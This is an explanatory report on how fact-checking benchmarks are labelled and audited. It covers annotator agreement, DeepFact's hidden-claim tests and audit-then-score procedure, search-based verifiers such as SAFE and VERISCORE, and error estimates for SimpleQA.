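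Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, found much better agreement between PolitiFact and Snopes, a site that checks rumours. They used word overlap to match similar claims and found 749 Snopes claims that PolitiFact had also checked. The two organisations gave identical ratings to 521 of them (69.6%). The researchers then read the other 228 to find out why the ratings differed:

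| Reason for the difference | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes used a more specific rating, such as "Miscaptioned" | 98 |
| The organisations focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The two claims differed in a key detail | 57 |
| Snopes checked the claim earlier and called it unproven | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

The two organisations contradicted each other only once, over whether Ben Carson had said that illegal immigrants caught voting should lose their citizenship. Carson's original column said "anyone", and the organisations disagreed about who that meant.

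Lee and colleagues conclude that the fact-checking organisations agree closely, and they do agree closely enough for readers who want to know whether a rumour is broadly true. Small differences matter more in a benchmark with a single gold label. For example, Snopes rated a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise "False", while PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because the members' office budgets had gone up. A benchmark that used one of these ratings as its gold label would mark a model wrong for giving the other.

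Excluding the 57 pairs that made different claims, the organisations gave the same rating 75% of the time (521 of 692). Also excluding the 98 pairs with incompatible ratings raises this to 88%. Both figures are approximate because the researchers read only the pairs with different ratings, so some of the 521 pairs with the same rating may also have made different claims.

The organisations don't always work independently, either. When PolitiFact checked a claim that the rapper DMX had a Covid-19 vaccine shortly before his heart attack, its article cited a Snopes check from three days earlier. They also mostly check dubious claims. PolitiFact rated only 11% of the claims it checked true or mostly true, so two organisations would often both rate a claim false by chance. Their high agreement is therefore a poor guide to what a builder should expect on a random sample of a model's claims.

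### When another annotator helps

Adding annotators helps when they make different mistakes. Suppose there are two possible labels and three annotators each choose the right one 80% of the time, with independent errors. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

A majority vote therefore raises accuracy from 80% to 89.6%. The gain is smaller for weaker annotators. On hard claims that each annotator gets right 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 35%.

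The gain also shrinks if all three annotators read the same top search result. Suppose that page misleads everyone on some of the claims, and on the rest the annotators make independent slips. The table keeps each annotator's accuracy at 80% and changes only how much of the error they share:

| Claims on which the page misleads everyone | Accuracy of one annotator | Accuracy of a majority of three | How often two annotators agree |
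|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 89.6% | 68% |
| 10% | 80% | 86.9% | 82% |
| 15% | 80% | 84.2% | 91% |
| 20% | 80% | 80.0% | 100% |

In the last row, every error comes from the shared page, so the second and third annotators don't improve accuracy. A builder who looked only at agreement would rank this team the best of the four.

Annotators can also share a gap in their evidence. The annotators hired for *VeriTrail* received the nine or ten news articles linked to each claim, but settling the label for 13% of the claims required other articles. Adding more annotators with the same articles wouldn't have solved this. The team solved it by having one of its members, who could search all 1,479 articles, label the claims too.

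Annotators can also share an error because one defers to the other. In a pilot for *DeepFact*, second annotators whose expertise didn't quite match the topic often deferred to the first annotator. *DeepFact* warns that this can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

The same problem affects checks on finished labels. Niwa and colleagues found 94% agreement on relabelled JSFactCheckBench claims, but this shows only that people read the chosen passages the same way. It can't show whether the original annotators missed a better page or whether the passage itself was wrong.

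A builder who also wants to test the search has to give the second annotator only the claim and the reference time. AVERITEC's annotators searched again when they relabelled 100 claims, which may partly explain why they agreed less often. If a builder can afford only one extra annotator, having that person search again will usually reveal more than having them reread the same passage.

### Testing experts with hidden claims

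A known-answer test measures accuracy directly. The builder hides claims with known labels among the others and counts how many each annotator gets right. The DeepFact team used one to test experts on an especially hard task, checking long research reports written by AI systems.

The experts were PhD students in fields such as control theory, public health and education. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the area they would be checking. Each wrote six research questions, received AI-written reports answering them, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The final test set has 15 reports, which implies only five experts. The experts earned about USD 30 an hour and knew they had to pass hidden tests to receive full pay.

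The team picked about 40 claims from each report, favouring claims that were important to its argument or that an automatic checker had marked as doubtful. Hidden claims made up about a quarter of each batch. Of the 143 in the final test set, 120 were false because the team had altered a real sentence from a report to add an error:

- In a report on antibiotic resistance in soil, they swapped the names of two studies, so that each appeared to have made the other's finding.
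- They changed the number of bacteria carrying a resistance gene from about one in 1,000 to one in 300.
- Where a report said that perseverance was among the factors linked to better listening scores in language learners, they called it the primary factor.

The other 23 claims were true. The team chose narrow claims with a citation, such as a single statistic. A language model and then a person checked that the cited source supported each one.

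Working alone, the experts labelled 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). This result is the team's main evidence that expert labels are too unreliable to treat as fixed.

#### What the 60.8% measures

The correct label for each hidden claim was either "supported" or "unsupported", and accuracy was the share of all 143 claims that the experts labeled correctly. Since 120 of the claims were false, someone who answered "unsupported" every time would have scored 83.9%, which is 23 points higher than the experts' score.

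The experts can still be useful despite this result, because anyone who always answered "unsupported" would do badly on the rest of the batch. Excluding the 120 altered claims, only 27% of the test claims were unsupported according to the final labels. The experts also didn't know that most of the hidden claims were false, and a reader who expects most sentences in a report to be right will miss many small changes.

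The score mainly shows how often the experts missed planted errors. If they accepted all 23 true claims, they caught 64 of the 120 false ones, or 53%. If they wrongly rejected some true claims, they must have caught more of the false ones to reach the same total. The last column below estimates their accuracy on a set of claims of which 27% are unsupported:

| True hidden claims accepted | Planted errors caught | Accuracy if 27% of claims are unsupported |
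|---|---|---|
| 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 80% | 57% | 74% |
| 60% | 61% | 60% |

The same 60.8% is therefore compatible with accuracy anywhere from about 60% to 87% on a more ordinary mixture of claims. The upper end is plausible because the true hidden claims were narrow and came with a citation. But ordinary true claims are often broader and harder to confirm, so experts might wrongly reject more of them. Natural errors may also be easier or harder to spot than planted ones. The 27% figure comes from labels the same experts produced with help from AI programs.

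About a month after the main study, the team checked its hidden claims by showing the experts how it had made each one. The experts agreed with the intended label for 99.3% of them. This is good evidence that the planted errors were in fact errors. It doesn't show that they resemble the mistakes AI systems make, although the team based them on mistakes it had seen in a pilot study.

Missing nearly half of the planted errors would still be a serious problem for a benchmark, because many fact-checkers are meant to catch false claims. Majority voting wouldn't fix it. If three experts were each right 60.8% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right only about 66% of the time.

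### Audit-then-score

Instead of adding more experts, the DeepFact team had its experts review the work of AI programs. In its procedure, called audit-then-score, the gold labels can change before a program receives its score:

1. Experts label every claim and give their reasons. These labels form the first version of the benchmark.
2. A program, called the challenger, checks every claim and gives its own label and reasons.
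3. Wherever its label differs from the current one, the challenger submits its evidence.
4. An auditor compares the two sets of reasons and changes the label only if the challenger's are better.
5. The accepted changes form a new version of the benchmark, and the team scores the challenger against it.

The original experts acted as auditors for three rounds, each with a stronger challenger than the last. The last two challengers were versions of DeepFact-Eval, the team's own search-based verifier. The team told the experts that both their own labels and the program's could be wrong, but didn't say how good the program was.

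| Round | Challenger | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First labels | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| Audit 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| Audit 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| Audit 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The three audits together took about half as much expert time as the first labelling. Experts had fewer disputes to settle in each round, and by the second audit they spent only about 30% as long on each claim as at the start. The team attributes some of this to the experts' growing familiarity with the reports and the evidence.

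A builder with less money could audit only some of the disputes. When the team recalculated the results with a random 75% of disputes audited in each round, accuracy still reached 89.5%. With 25% audited, it reached 76.2%. Also requiring an AI auditor to approve each change made little difference. Final accuracy was then 90.2%, one fewer hidden claim labeled correctly than with the experts alone.

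#### Who corrected whom

DeepFact also reports what happened to each hidden claim in the first audit. The counts below follow from its percentages:

| Expert at first | Program | Expert after the audit | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | 5.6% |
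| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 2.8% |

Experts switched from a right answer to the program's wrong one on 2.8% of all hidden claims, but this could happen only when the expert was right at first and the program was wrong. There were 23 such cases, and the expert switched in four of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 37%. When only the program was right, the experts accepted 32 of 40 corrections (80%).

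On their own, the experts were right on 61% of the hidden claims and the program on 73%. After the audit, the experts were right on 80%, so they did more than copy the program.

The procedure covers only disagreements between the expert and the program, so a mistake they share stays in the benchmark until a later challenger labels the claim correctly. Of the 28 errors left after the first audit, 16 were claims that both had gotten wrong.

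#### What explains the rise

DeepFact attributes the rise from 60.8% to 90.9% to experts being better at auditing than at labelling alone. The program's evidence probably helped a great deal, because the largest group of changes in the first audit came from experts accepting a correct challenge. But at least three other things could also have contributed.

The experts saw the same claims up to four times. The team presents this repetition as an advantage because it encourages people to reconsider. But people may notice something new when they reread a difficult sentence, with or without a program. No comparison group of experts looked again without the program's help, so the study can't separate the effect of rereading from the effect of the program. The experts' answers didn't improve on any of the 16 claims that they and the program had both got wrong, but this doesn't help separate the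 effects, because no dispute prompted the experts to look at those claims again.

The experts may also have learned what a planted error looks like. They knew the batches contained hidden tests, and each successful challenge to an altered sentence gave them another example. Someone who has just seen two swapped citations will probably check the next citation more carefully. That skill would raise the test score more than the accuracy of the other labels.

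Finally, the audits may have made the experts more suspicious in general. Because 84% of the hidden claims were false, rejecting more claims would usually raise the score, even if it meant rejecting some true ones. The final accuracy of 90.9% leaves 13 errors. If all 13 were true claims that the experts rejected, then the experts misjudged more than half of the 23 true claims. Separate results for true and false claims would show whether this happened.

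The later improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. The team repeatedly resampled whole reports and estimated that accuracy rose by 4.9 points in the last round, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 7.9. But resampling can't rule out the three explanations above, because they would affect every report. In a separate check a month later, the experts gave the same label as before to 92.7% of the ordinary claims. They could see all the programs' verdicts and reasons while labeling, so this check tests consistency more than accuracy.

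#### Who benefits from the changes

Audit-then-score gives the challenger an advantage, because labels change only to match its answers and so no audit can lower its score. Suppose a program matches the current label on 70 of 100 claims and disputes the other 30. If the auditor accepts 20 of its challenges, its score rises to 90. If five of those acceptances are wrong, the program gains five points for its own mistakes, and a better program that later answers those five claims correctly loses five points.

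The DeepFact team recognises that repeated updates could fit the benchmark to the habits of the programs and auditors that shaped it. The team plans to have AI auditors do most future updates and to bring experts back whenever those updates have changed more than 5% of the labels. It also tells users to state which version of the benchmark each score comes from. A further safeguard would be to collect challenges from several unrelated programs before changing any label, then score all the programs on the same new version.

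### Building a better known-answer test

DeepFact's hidden claims took little work to make because the team only had to confirm that its edit had introduced an error. Other builders can use the same method, but their mixture of hidden claims should resemble the claims they want to label. If about a quarter of those are likely to be false, about a quarter of the hidden claims should be too. If that leaves too few false claims to measure accuracy on them, the builder can include more and report accuracy for true and false claims separately. The average of the two is a fairer single score than overall accuracy, because someone who always gives the same answer gets 50%.

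The test also needs enough claims to tell good annotators from bad ones. An annotator who gets 16 of 20 right scores 80%, but their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Twenty claims are enough to catch someone who isn't trying, but not to separate a good annotator from an average one. Pooling the results of several annotators gives a more precise estimate of the team's overall accuracy.

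Some hidden claims should test searching as well as reading. For example, the first search result for a claim might be wrong and an official record lower down right. Builders should also test the "not enough information" label. They can write claims about private matters that no public page could settle, such as what an ordinary person had for breakfast on a particular day, and see whether annotators label them "refuted" after finding nothing.

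If annotators will see the same batch more than once, the builder should add new hidden claims each time, so that the score doesn't depend on remembering the old ones. The builder should also return a random part of the batch to annotators without any help from a program. Comparing that part with the rest would show how much of the improvement comes from the program and how much from a second look.

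## Handing the search to a language model

A search-based verifier is an automatic fact-checker that does its own searching, usually a language model with a search tool. *DeepFact* used such verifiers to challenge the experts' labels. Verifiers are much cheaper than annotators, but they miss evidence for many of the same reasons, and for a few that don't apply to annotators.

### What can go wrong at each step

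Suppose someone asks what castles looked like inside, and the answer praises Castello Maniace in Siracusa and adds that "it was built from 1232 to 1239".

A verifier starts by splitting the answer into claims short enough to check separately, which can lose the connection between facts. *VERISCORE* gives the example of a sentence that says Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Any encyclopedia confirms the impeachment, but the sentence is mainly about the precedent.

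The verifier then restores missing context, here by replacing "it" with the castle's name. If it picks the wrong name, every later search will be for the wrong thing. Supplying the whole answer as context can also distort the verdict. Niwa and colleagues gave LLM-jp-4, an open Japanese model, the passage that decided each claim, and it labelled 54% of claims "supported". When they added the original question and answer, the figure rose to 93%, although they had instructed the model to judge only the claim. The model apparently treated the answer as evidence for the claims taken from it. The commercial models GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 were much less affected.

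Some verifiers, including SAFE, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, next drop claims that seem irrelevant to the question. *VERISCORE* reports a test on five texts in which SAFE removed 11% of 211 claims, though 58% of the removed claims were relevant. SAFE also removed the construction dates of Castello Maniace. A removed claim gets no label, so it doesn't count for or against the model that wrote it.

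The verifier then writes search queries for the remaining claims. VERISCORE uses the claim as the query, which tends to miss pages that are worded differently. In *FactSearch*, Fang and Mackenzie (2026) have a model write two queries per claim and send them to five search engines. They avoid commercial search services because the providers can change their rankings at any time, which may change a verifier's score even when the verifier stays the same.

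Most early verifiers read only the snippets on the results page, which may leave out the deciding sentence. But when the VERISCORE team read the full pages for 15 claims that annotators had found inconclusive from snippets, this settled only one. Two were too vague to check, and further searching on the other 12 produced only weak evidence against one. In most of these cases, the search had returned the wrong pages or no right page existed.

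The verifier must then label the claim, and many systems allow only two labels. VERISCORE merges "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported". In its human study of 320 claims, 144 fell into that merged group. The evidence contradicted only nine of them and was inconclusive for the rest, so someone who reads "unsupported" as "false" would be badly misled.

Finally, the verifier has to stop searching. Some systems stop after one search, while others continue until the model is confident. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested the second approach with Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 AVERITEC claims. The model requested another search on only 16 claims, but its final label was wrong on 33, so it stopped after one search on at least 17 of the claims it got wrong.

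### From Wikipedia to Google Search

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) avoided most of these problems by choosing an easy subject. It asked models for biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, split each biography into short facts, and checked each one against Wikipedia. A biography's score is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports. This assumes that support is never debatable, that every fact matters equally, and that Wikipedia doesn't contradict itself. Biographies meet these conditions reasonably well, but most other kinds of answer don't.

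Freelancers did the first round of checking for about USD 4 per biography and found that Wikipedia supported 58% of ChatGPT's facts. Min and colleagues then automated the work, and their best program estimated a model's overall score to within two percentage points. That is accurate enough for comparing models, but many individual labels could still be wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If a program checks a hundred facts, wrongly rejecting ten true ones and wrongly accepting ten false ones, its overall score is exactly right even though 20% of its labels are wrong.

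SAFE uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia, so it can check answers on any subject. It splits an answer into facts, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, drops the irrelevant ones, and sends a series of queries for each remaining fact. DailyAI reports that the original version ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was a cheap model even then.

#### SAFE against human annotators

Google DeepMind compared SAFE's labels with human labels for about 16,000 facts, and the labels matched on 72%, according to Maginative's *Google DeepMind's New Research Shows LLMs Can Outperform Humans in Fact-Checking*. VentureBeat reports that SAFE was right in 76 of a sample of 100 disagreements. Global Village Space puts SAFE's cost at about a twentieth of the annotators', which would be roughly 20 cents per biography if annotators cost USD 4. Google DeepMind described SAFE's performance as "superhuman".

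If SAFE and the annotators were both right whenever they agreed, SAFE's overall accuracy would be 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.76, or 93%, and the annotators' would be at most 79%. But they may have shared some mistakes, which would lower both figures. The 76% comes from only 100 disputes, so the true share in which SAFE is right could be anywhere from about 67% to 83%. The 72% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that called every fact "supported" would have matched roughly 59% of the human labels.

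A larger problem is that SAFE and the human annotators used different evidence. The human labels came from FActScore, whose freelancers had to judge each fact against English Wikipedia, while SAFE could use anything it found through Google. One biography said that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities. Wikipedia didn't mention this, so "not supported" was the right label under the freelancers' rules, even if a news site reported the donations. In a sample of 30 facts that the freelancers had rejected, Min and colleagues put seven in a category made up largely of such omissions, and three more were annotators' mistakes. Some of SAFE's 76 wins therefore probably reflect wider access to evidence rather than better judgement, though that access is still an advantage for someone who wants to know whether a claim is true.

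The result also depends on who settled the 100 disputes and what they saw. A judge who compares SAFE's written reasons and links with a human label that has no explanation will tend to side with SAFE. A fair test would show the judge both labels without saying which came from SAFE, and let the judge search the web freely.

The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that "superhuman" here might mean only better than an underpaid crowd worker. The freelancers earned USD 15–25 an hour, so "underpaid" may be unfair. But he is right that they weren't professional fact-checkers, so the comparison can't show that SAFE is better than a professional.

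#### Choosing what to check

SAFE's only comparison with human labels used biographies, and VERISCORE (2024) addressed other kinds of text. SAFE extracts everything, including "3.2 is a number", and turned one description of a museum into four overlapping claims, the first of which was "Longwood House is a place". VERISCORE extracts only checkable claims and uses the neighbouring sentences to identify what each pronoun refers to.

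In 360 comparisons, human raters preferred VERISCORE's list of claims to SAFE's 93% of the time. The test favoured VERISCORE because the raters had to look for lists without uncheckable content, and because the team left out SAFE's relevance step to save money. That step would have removed some of the trivial claims, but also useful ones.

VERISCORE also borrows a scoring formula from SAFE that rewards a model for saying enough as well as for being right. If S is the number of supported claims in an answer, C the total number of claims and K the number that a full answer should contain:

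precision = S / C

recall = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If K is 32, an answer with 16 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.5 and a score of 0.62. If the verifier searches poorly and fails to find support for four of those 16 claims, precision and recall both fall, and the model's score drops to 0.46.

### A harder test on research reports

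Long research reports written by AI are much harder to check than biographies, because the evidence for one sentence may be spread over several scientific papers. *DeepFact* compared verifiers on 621 sentences from such reports. All the systems in the table below used GPT-4.1 unless marked otherwise. The third column of figures is calculated from the others, which imply that about 61% of the sentences had the gold label "supported".

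| Verifier | Accuracy | Supported claims recognised (recall) | Unsupported claims caught | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERISCORE | 52.5% | 37.0% | 77% | Negligible |
| FactCheck-GPT | 55.0% | 51.2% | 61% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 80% | Negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | 59% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 22% | USD 0.18 |
| GPT-Researcher, deeper search | 68.3% | 99.2% | 20% | USD 0.28 |
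| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | 56% | USD 0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 76% | USD 1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | 80% | Not reported |

The table omits SmolAgents, the challenger in the first audit, because its reported figures imply that only 41% of the sentences were supported, which doesn't fit the other rows.

Labelling every sentence "supported" would score about 61%, higher than any of the first four systems. SAFE and GPT-Researcher differ widely in accuracy, but the average of their two middle columns is about 60% for both. SAFE rejects too many sentences. GPT-Researcher accepts too many, but it scores higher on accuracy mainly because most of the sentences were supported.

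#### Why snippet readers reject so much

SAFE and similar systems search for a snippet that confirms the claim. A single snippet seldom confirms a sentence from a research report, because the evidence may be split between a table in one paper and a definition in another. When the search finds no match, the system labels the claim "unsupported", whether the claim is false or the search was poor.

DeepFact's method of combining labels makes this worse. SAFE judges individual facts, and DeepFact counted a sentence as unsupported if SAFE rejected any fact in it. The gold labels follow the same rule, but it means that a true sentence is rejected if SAFE misses the support for just one of its facts. If a true sentence contains four facts and SAFE finds support for each one 80% of the time, it accepts the whole sentence only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). SAFE's measured recall was 40.6%, so it may do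 considerably better on single facts than the table suggests.

#### Why searching deeper didn't help

The DeepFact team adapted GPT-Researcher, a general research program, to check claims. A larger search budget raised its cost by more than half but left its accuracy about the same, with a drop of 0.8 points, or about five sentences. The program already recognised 98.9% of the supported claims, so finding more support could barely help. About 98% of its errors were unsupported claims that it had accepted. The DeepFact team explains that such systems accept pages on the right topic as proof, and more searching brings in more of these pages. If a program misses the difference between "a factor" and "the primary factor", giving it ten papers instead of five won't fix the error.

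DeepFact-Eval is designed to fix this by generating questions about each document. It reads the whole report for context, writes up to five search queries, and has a cheaper model summarise the pages it finds. It then writes follow-up questions about details that the claim depends on but the summaries left out. If there is still too little evidence, it can search once more. Checking related claims together cuts the cost by about 80%, but the share of unsupported claims it catches falls from 76% to 56%. The team calls the loss of quality minimal, which is hard to accept for a tool meant to find errors.

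#### How far to trust the winner

DeepFact-Eval also had the challenger's advantage in this test, because its GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 versions had already helped to change the gold labels, while SAFE, VERISCORE and GPT-Researcher were never used to dispute any. The size of the advantage is unknown. It probably doesn't explain all of the 27-point lead over SAFE, but it could matter a great deal when systems are only a few points apart.

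DeepFact-Eval's results on benchmarks it did not help to label are a better guide. It matched 84.6% of the gold labels on 188 scientific claims from Fact or Fiction and 82% on 200 claims from Factcheck-Bench, with undecided claims left out of both. On 200 sentences from ExpertQA, where specialists had judged models' answers, it matched only 55%. Experts then re-examined its disagreements with the first two benchmarks, and the cases where they sided with it raised its estimated accuracy to 94.7% and 93%. They didn't re-examine the claims where it agreed with the gold labels, so the re-examination could only raise the estimates.

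### Results on one benchmark rarely carry over

Usmanova and colleagues ran the same methods on four datasets. SANCTUARY and AIC CTU were the two best systems in a 2025 AVERITEC-based contest that allowed only open models on modest hardware. The simplest method in the table uses no evidence and learns from the training claims which words tend to go with which label.

| Method (macro-F1) | AVERITEC | Fact or Fiction | ClimateCheck | CLIMATE-FEVER |
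|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the claim only | 37.1 | 39.6 | 59.5 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, claim only | 43.4 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with search results | 43.2 | 44.9 | 32.0 | 34.7 |
| SANCTUARY | 48.2 | 70.0 | 31.5 | 38.9 |
| AIC CTU | 37.1 | 48.2 | 28.7 | 33.6 |

SANCTUARY is far ahead on Fact or Fiction but far behind the word-counting method on ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts with scientific abstracts. Word counting can't check a fact, so its success there shows that many of the labels can be predicted from the wording of the posts. The word-counting method also had ClimateCheck's own training data, and SANCTUARY didn't. Still, a builder who chose SANCTUARY for its score on scientific claims would have got much worse results than expected on posts about science.

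Even the contest's winner depends on the measure. AIC CTU won on the official score, which requires evidence similar to what human annotators wrote, but SANCTUARY gave the correct label more often (71% of the time, against 61% for AIC CTU).

Replacing the search results with evidence that human annotators had collected raised the Llama models' accuracy by 14 to 22 points. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that search is the main bottleneck. They are probably right, but the figures overstate what a better search engine could achieve, because AVERITEC's annotators had already done part of the reasoning when they wrote the questions and answers.

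### Stronger models still depend on the evidence

The same team repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. On the 63 AVERITEC claims, its accuracy was:

- 81.0% from the claim alone
- 38.1% with three passages from a simple word-matching search
- 47.6% when it could ask for a second search
- 87.3% with the annotators' evidence

The drop from 81% to 38% probably has the same cause as SAFE's low recall. A model that has to judge a claim from irrelevant passages will often answer "not enough information", and few AVERITEC claims have that gold label. The search was also much cruder than a live search engine. The 81% may be too high, because Opus 4.8 has probably seen some of the fact-checks behind these claims in training. It may do much worse on a claim that nobody has checked. On this sample, the model labeled only four more claims correctly with the annotators' evidence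 than from memory.

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna and Yan (2025) found a similar pattern when they tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. Live web search brought only moderate gains, even though PolitiFact's own articles were online. Giving the models PolitiFact's summaries raised macro-F1 by 233% on average, enough to take a score of 0.2 to about 0.67. The models had to choose among six ratings, as Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* explains, so a model that answered "False" for "Mostly False" got no credit. Because the summaries come from the organisation whose ratings the models had to predict, the study shows that models can use a good fact-check when they have one, but it doesn't show that they could produce one.

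Results are better on simple questions. With GPT-5.2, Fang and Mackenzie's FactSearch labelled 92.7% of claims correctly on a set of 50 questions and answers. But it judged only 82% of whole answers correctly, because one wrong claim label can make the verdict on the whole answer wrong. It tended to mark a claim "not factual" when its sources conflicted. Fang and Mackenzie consider this the safer mistake, which is reasonable for a warning shown to a reader. In a gold label, it would penalise models for claims that are only disputed.

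Overall accuracy can also hide a model's weakness on central claims, the ones that directly answer the question. In JSFactCheckBench, the gap between central and side claims was statistically significant for three of the six models that Niwa and colleagues tested. When given the page that annotators had relied on, Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 74.6%, but was right on only 67% of central claims, compared with 77% of side claims. GPT-5.1 had nearly the same overall accuracy but was right on 70.7% of central claims. Side claims outnumbered central ones by about five to two, so they have more weight in the overall figure. The two groups had nearly the same mix of labels, so a difference in that mix does not explain the gap.

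### Which claims to give a model, and how to check its work

A verifier is most useful for specific claims about named people, places and events, where one page is likely to state the fact outright. In VERISCORE's tests, the claims that search results supported mostly read like encyclopedia sentences. A model can label these claims first, as long as it records the page and passage it used.

People should check claims that link several facts, such as one event causing another, and claims on which sources conflict. They should also check every claim that directly answers the question, since models are weaker on these claims and errors in them do more harm. A person should also search before an "unsupported" label with no contradicting passage becomes a gold label.

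A person can check random samples of the remaining claims, one from each label, because a verifier's two labels can differ greatly in reliability. On DeepFact-Bench, about 54% of SAFE's "unsupported" labels were wrong, compared with 24% of its "supported" ones. For GPT-Researcher, about 7% of "unsupported" labels and 33% of "supported" ones were wrong. A single sample drawn from both labels together would not show which label needs more checking.

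Separate samples also let the builder correct the totals. Suppose a verifier labels 400 of 1,000 claims "supported" and 600 "unsupported". A person checks 100 of each and finds that 10 of the "supported" labels and 30 of the "unsupported" ones are wrong:

estimated number of supported claims = 400 × 0.90 + 600 × 0.30 = 540

The verifier's figure of 40% should therefore be about 54%. This corrects the overall rate but not the individual labels, so a builder who needs 1,000 reliable gold labels would still have to recheck the other 500 "unsupported" claims.

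Like second annotators, the people who check the sample should search for themselves before they see the existing label. They also need to check enough claims, because even if they check 60 labels and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 5%.

At DeepFact-Eval's price, labelling 1,000 claims would cost about USD 1,160, and having people check 200 of them at JSFactCheckBench's rate of USD 7.50 each would add USD 1,500. Having people label all 1,000 would cost USD 7,500. The actual saving is probably smaller, because the central and disputed claims also need a person, and JSFactCheckBench's annotators didn't have to do their own searching.

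## Auditing a published benchmark for wrong labels

Even a carefully built published benchmark contains some wrong labels, and rechecking every item by hand would take about as much work as labelling it again. Most benchmark audits therefore use language models to choose which items people should recheck. DeepFact's audit-then-score does this each time it scores a new program, but most audits happen once, after a benchmark has been in use for months or years.

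### How an audit works

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The auditors run several strong models on every item.
2. They collect the items where a model's answer contradicts the gold label.
3. People examine those items and decide whether the label is wrong, the model is wrong, or the item is ambiguous.
4. The auditors correct the wrong labels, remove items they can't repair, and mark any they can't settle as uncertain.

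Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 2,000 labels are wrong. A reviewer who checks items at random will find about one wrong label in every 20 items. If models' answers differ from 300 of the labels, including 80 of the wrong ones, a reviewer who checks only those 300 will find more than one in every four.

### Errors that models share with annotators

The other 20 wrong labels in this example stay in the benchmark because the models gave the same wrong answers as the annotators. This can easily happen with labels from web searches. An annotator may copy a wrong date from a popular page, and a model may have learned the same date from that page or from sites that repeat it. The model then gets a point for its mistake, while a model that knows the right date gets none.

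An audit therefore leaves a benchmark in which most wrong labels inflate models' scores, whereas before the audit most of them lowered scores.

Using models from different developers helps a little, but they have all learned from much of the same web. It's better to estimate how many wrong labels remain by having people recheck a random sample of the items that no model disputed, using sources other than the original ones. If they find two wrong labels in a sample of 100, the best estimate for all 1,700 undisputed items is 34, though with such a small sample the true number could be from about 10 to 120.

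### SimpleQA and its 3% error rate

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built it. One trainer (OpenAI's word for an annotator) wrote a question and found the answer online. A second trainer answered it without seeing the first answer, and the team kept the question only if the answers matched.

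The team then gave 1,000 randomly chosen questions to a third trainer. A ChatGPT-based grader judged that 94.4% of this trainer's answers matched the gold answers, and the team examined the other 56 by hand:

| Cause of the mismatch | Answers |
|---|---|
| The grader wrongly marked a good answer as incorrect | 15 |
| The third trainer's answer was incomplete | 7 |
| The third trainer contradicted the source they cited | 6 |
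| The question or its gold answer had a real problem | 28 |

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) estimates an error rate of about 3% from the last row. Given the sample size, the rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 4%.

The 3% includes ambiguous items as well as label errors. One common problem was missing detail, such as a question that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Another was disagreement between reputable sources, such as two websites that gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Some questions had two correct answers. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

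The estimate is also likely to be too low. This check used a person instead of a model to find suspect labels, but the team still examined only the mismatches, so they would have missed any wrong label that the third trainer agreed with. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, so all three trainers could easily have copied the same mistake from the same entry. The third trainer could also have matched the gold answer to an ambiguous question by reading the question the same way as the first two.

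### Why a later team removed 12%

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Google cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions. They first removed questions that shared a source page or closely resembled each other, including most of the 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They dropped another 809 because the publishers of the source pages had restricted how AI companies could use their sites. After balancing the topics and answer types, they had 1,218 questions.

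The team then compared the original source pages with answers from several models that could search the web. They removed 101 questions that were clearly ambiguous or had more than one answer in the sources, and another 44 because the sources gave numbers more than 5% away from the gold answer. In total, they removed 145 of the 1,218 questions, or 12%.

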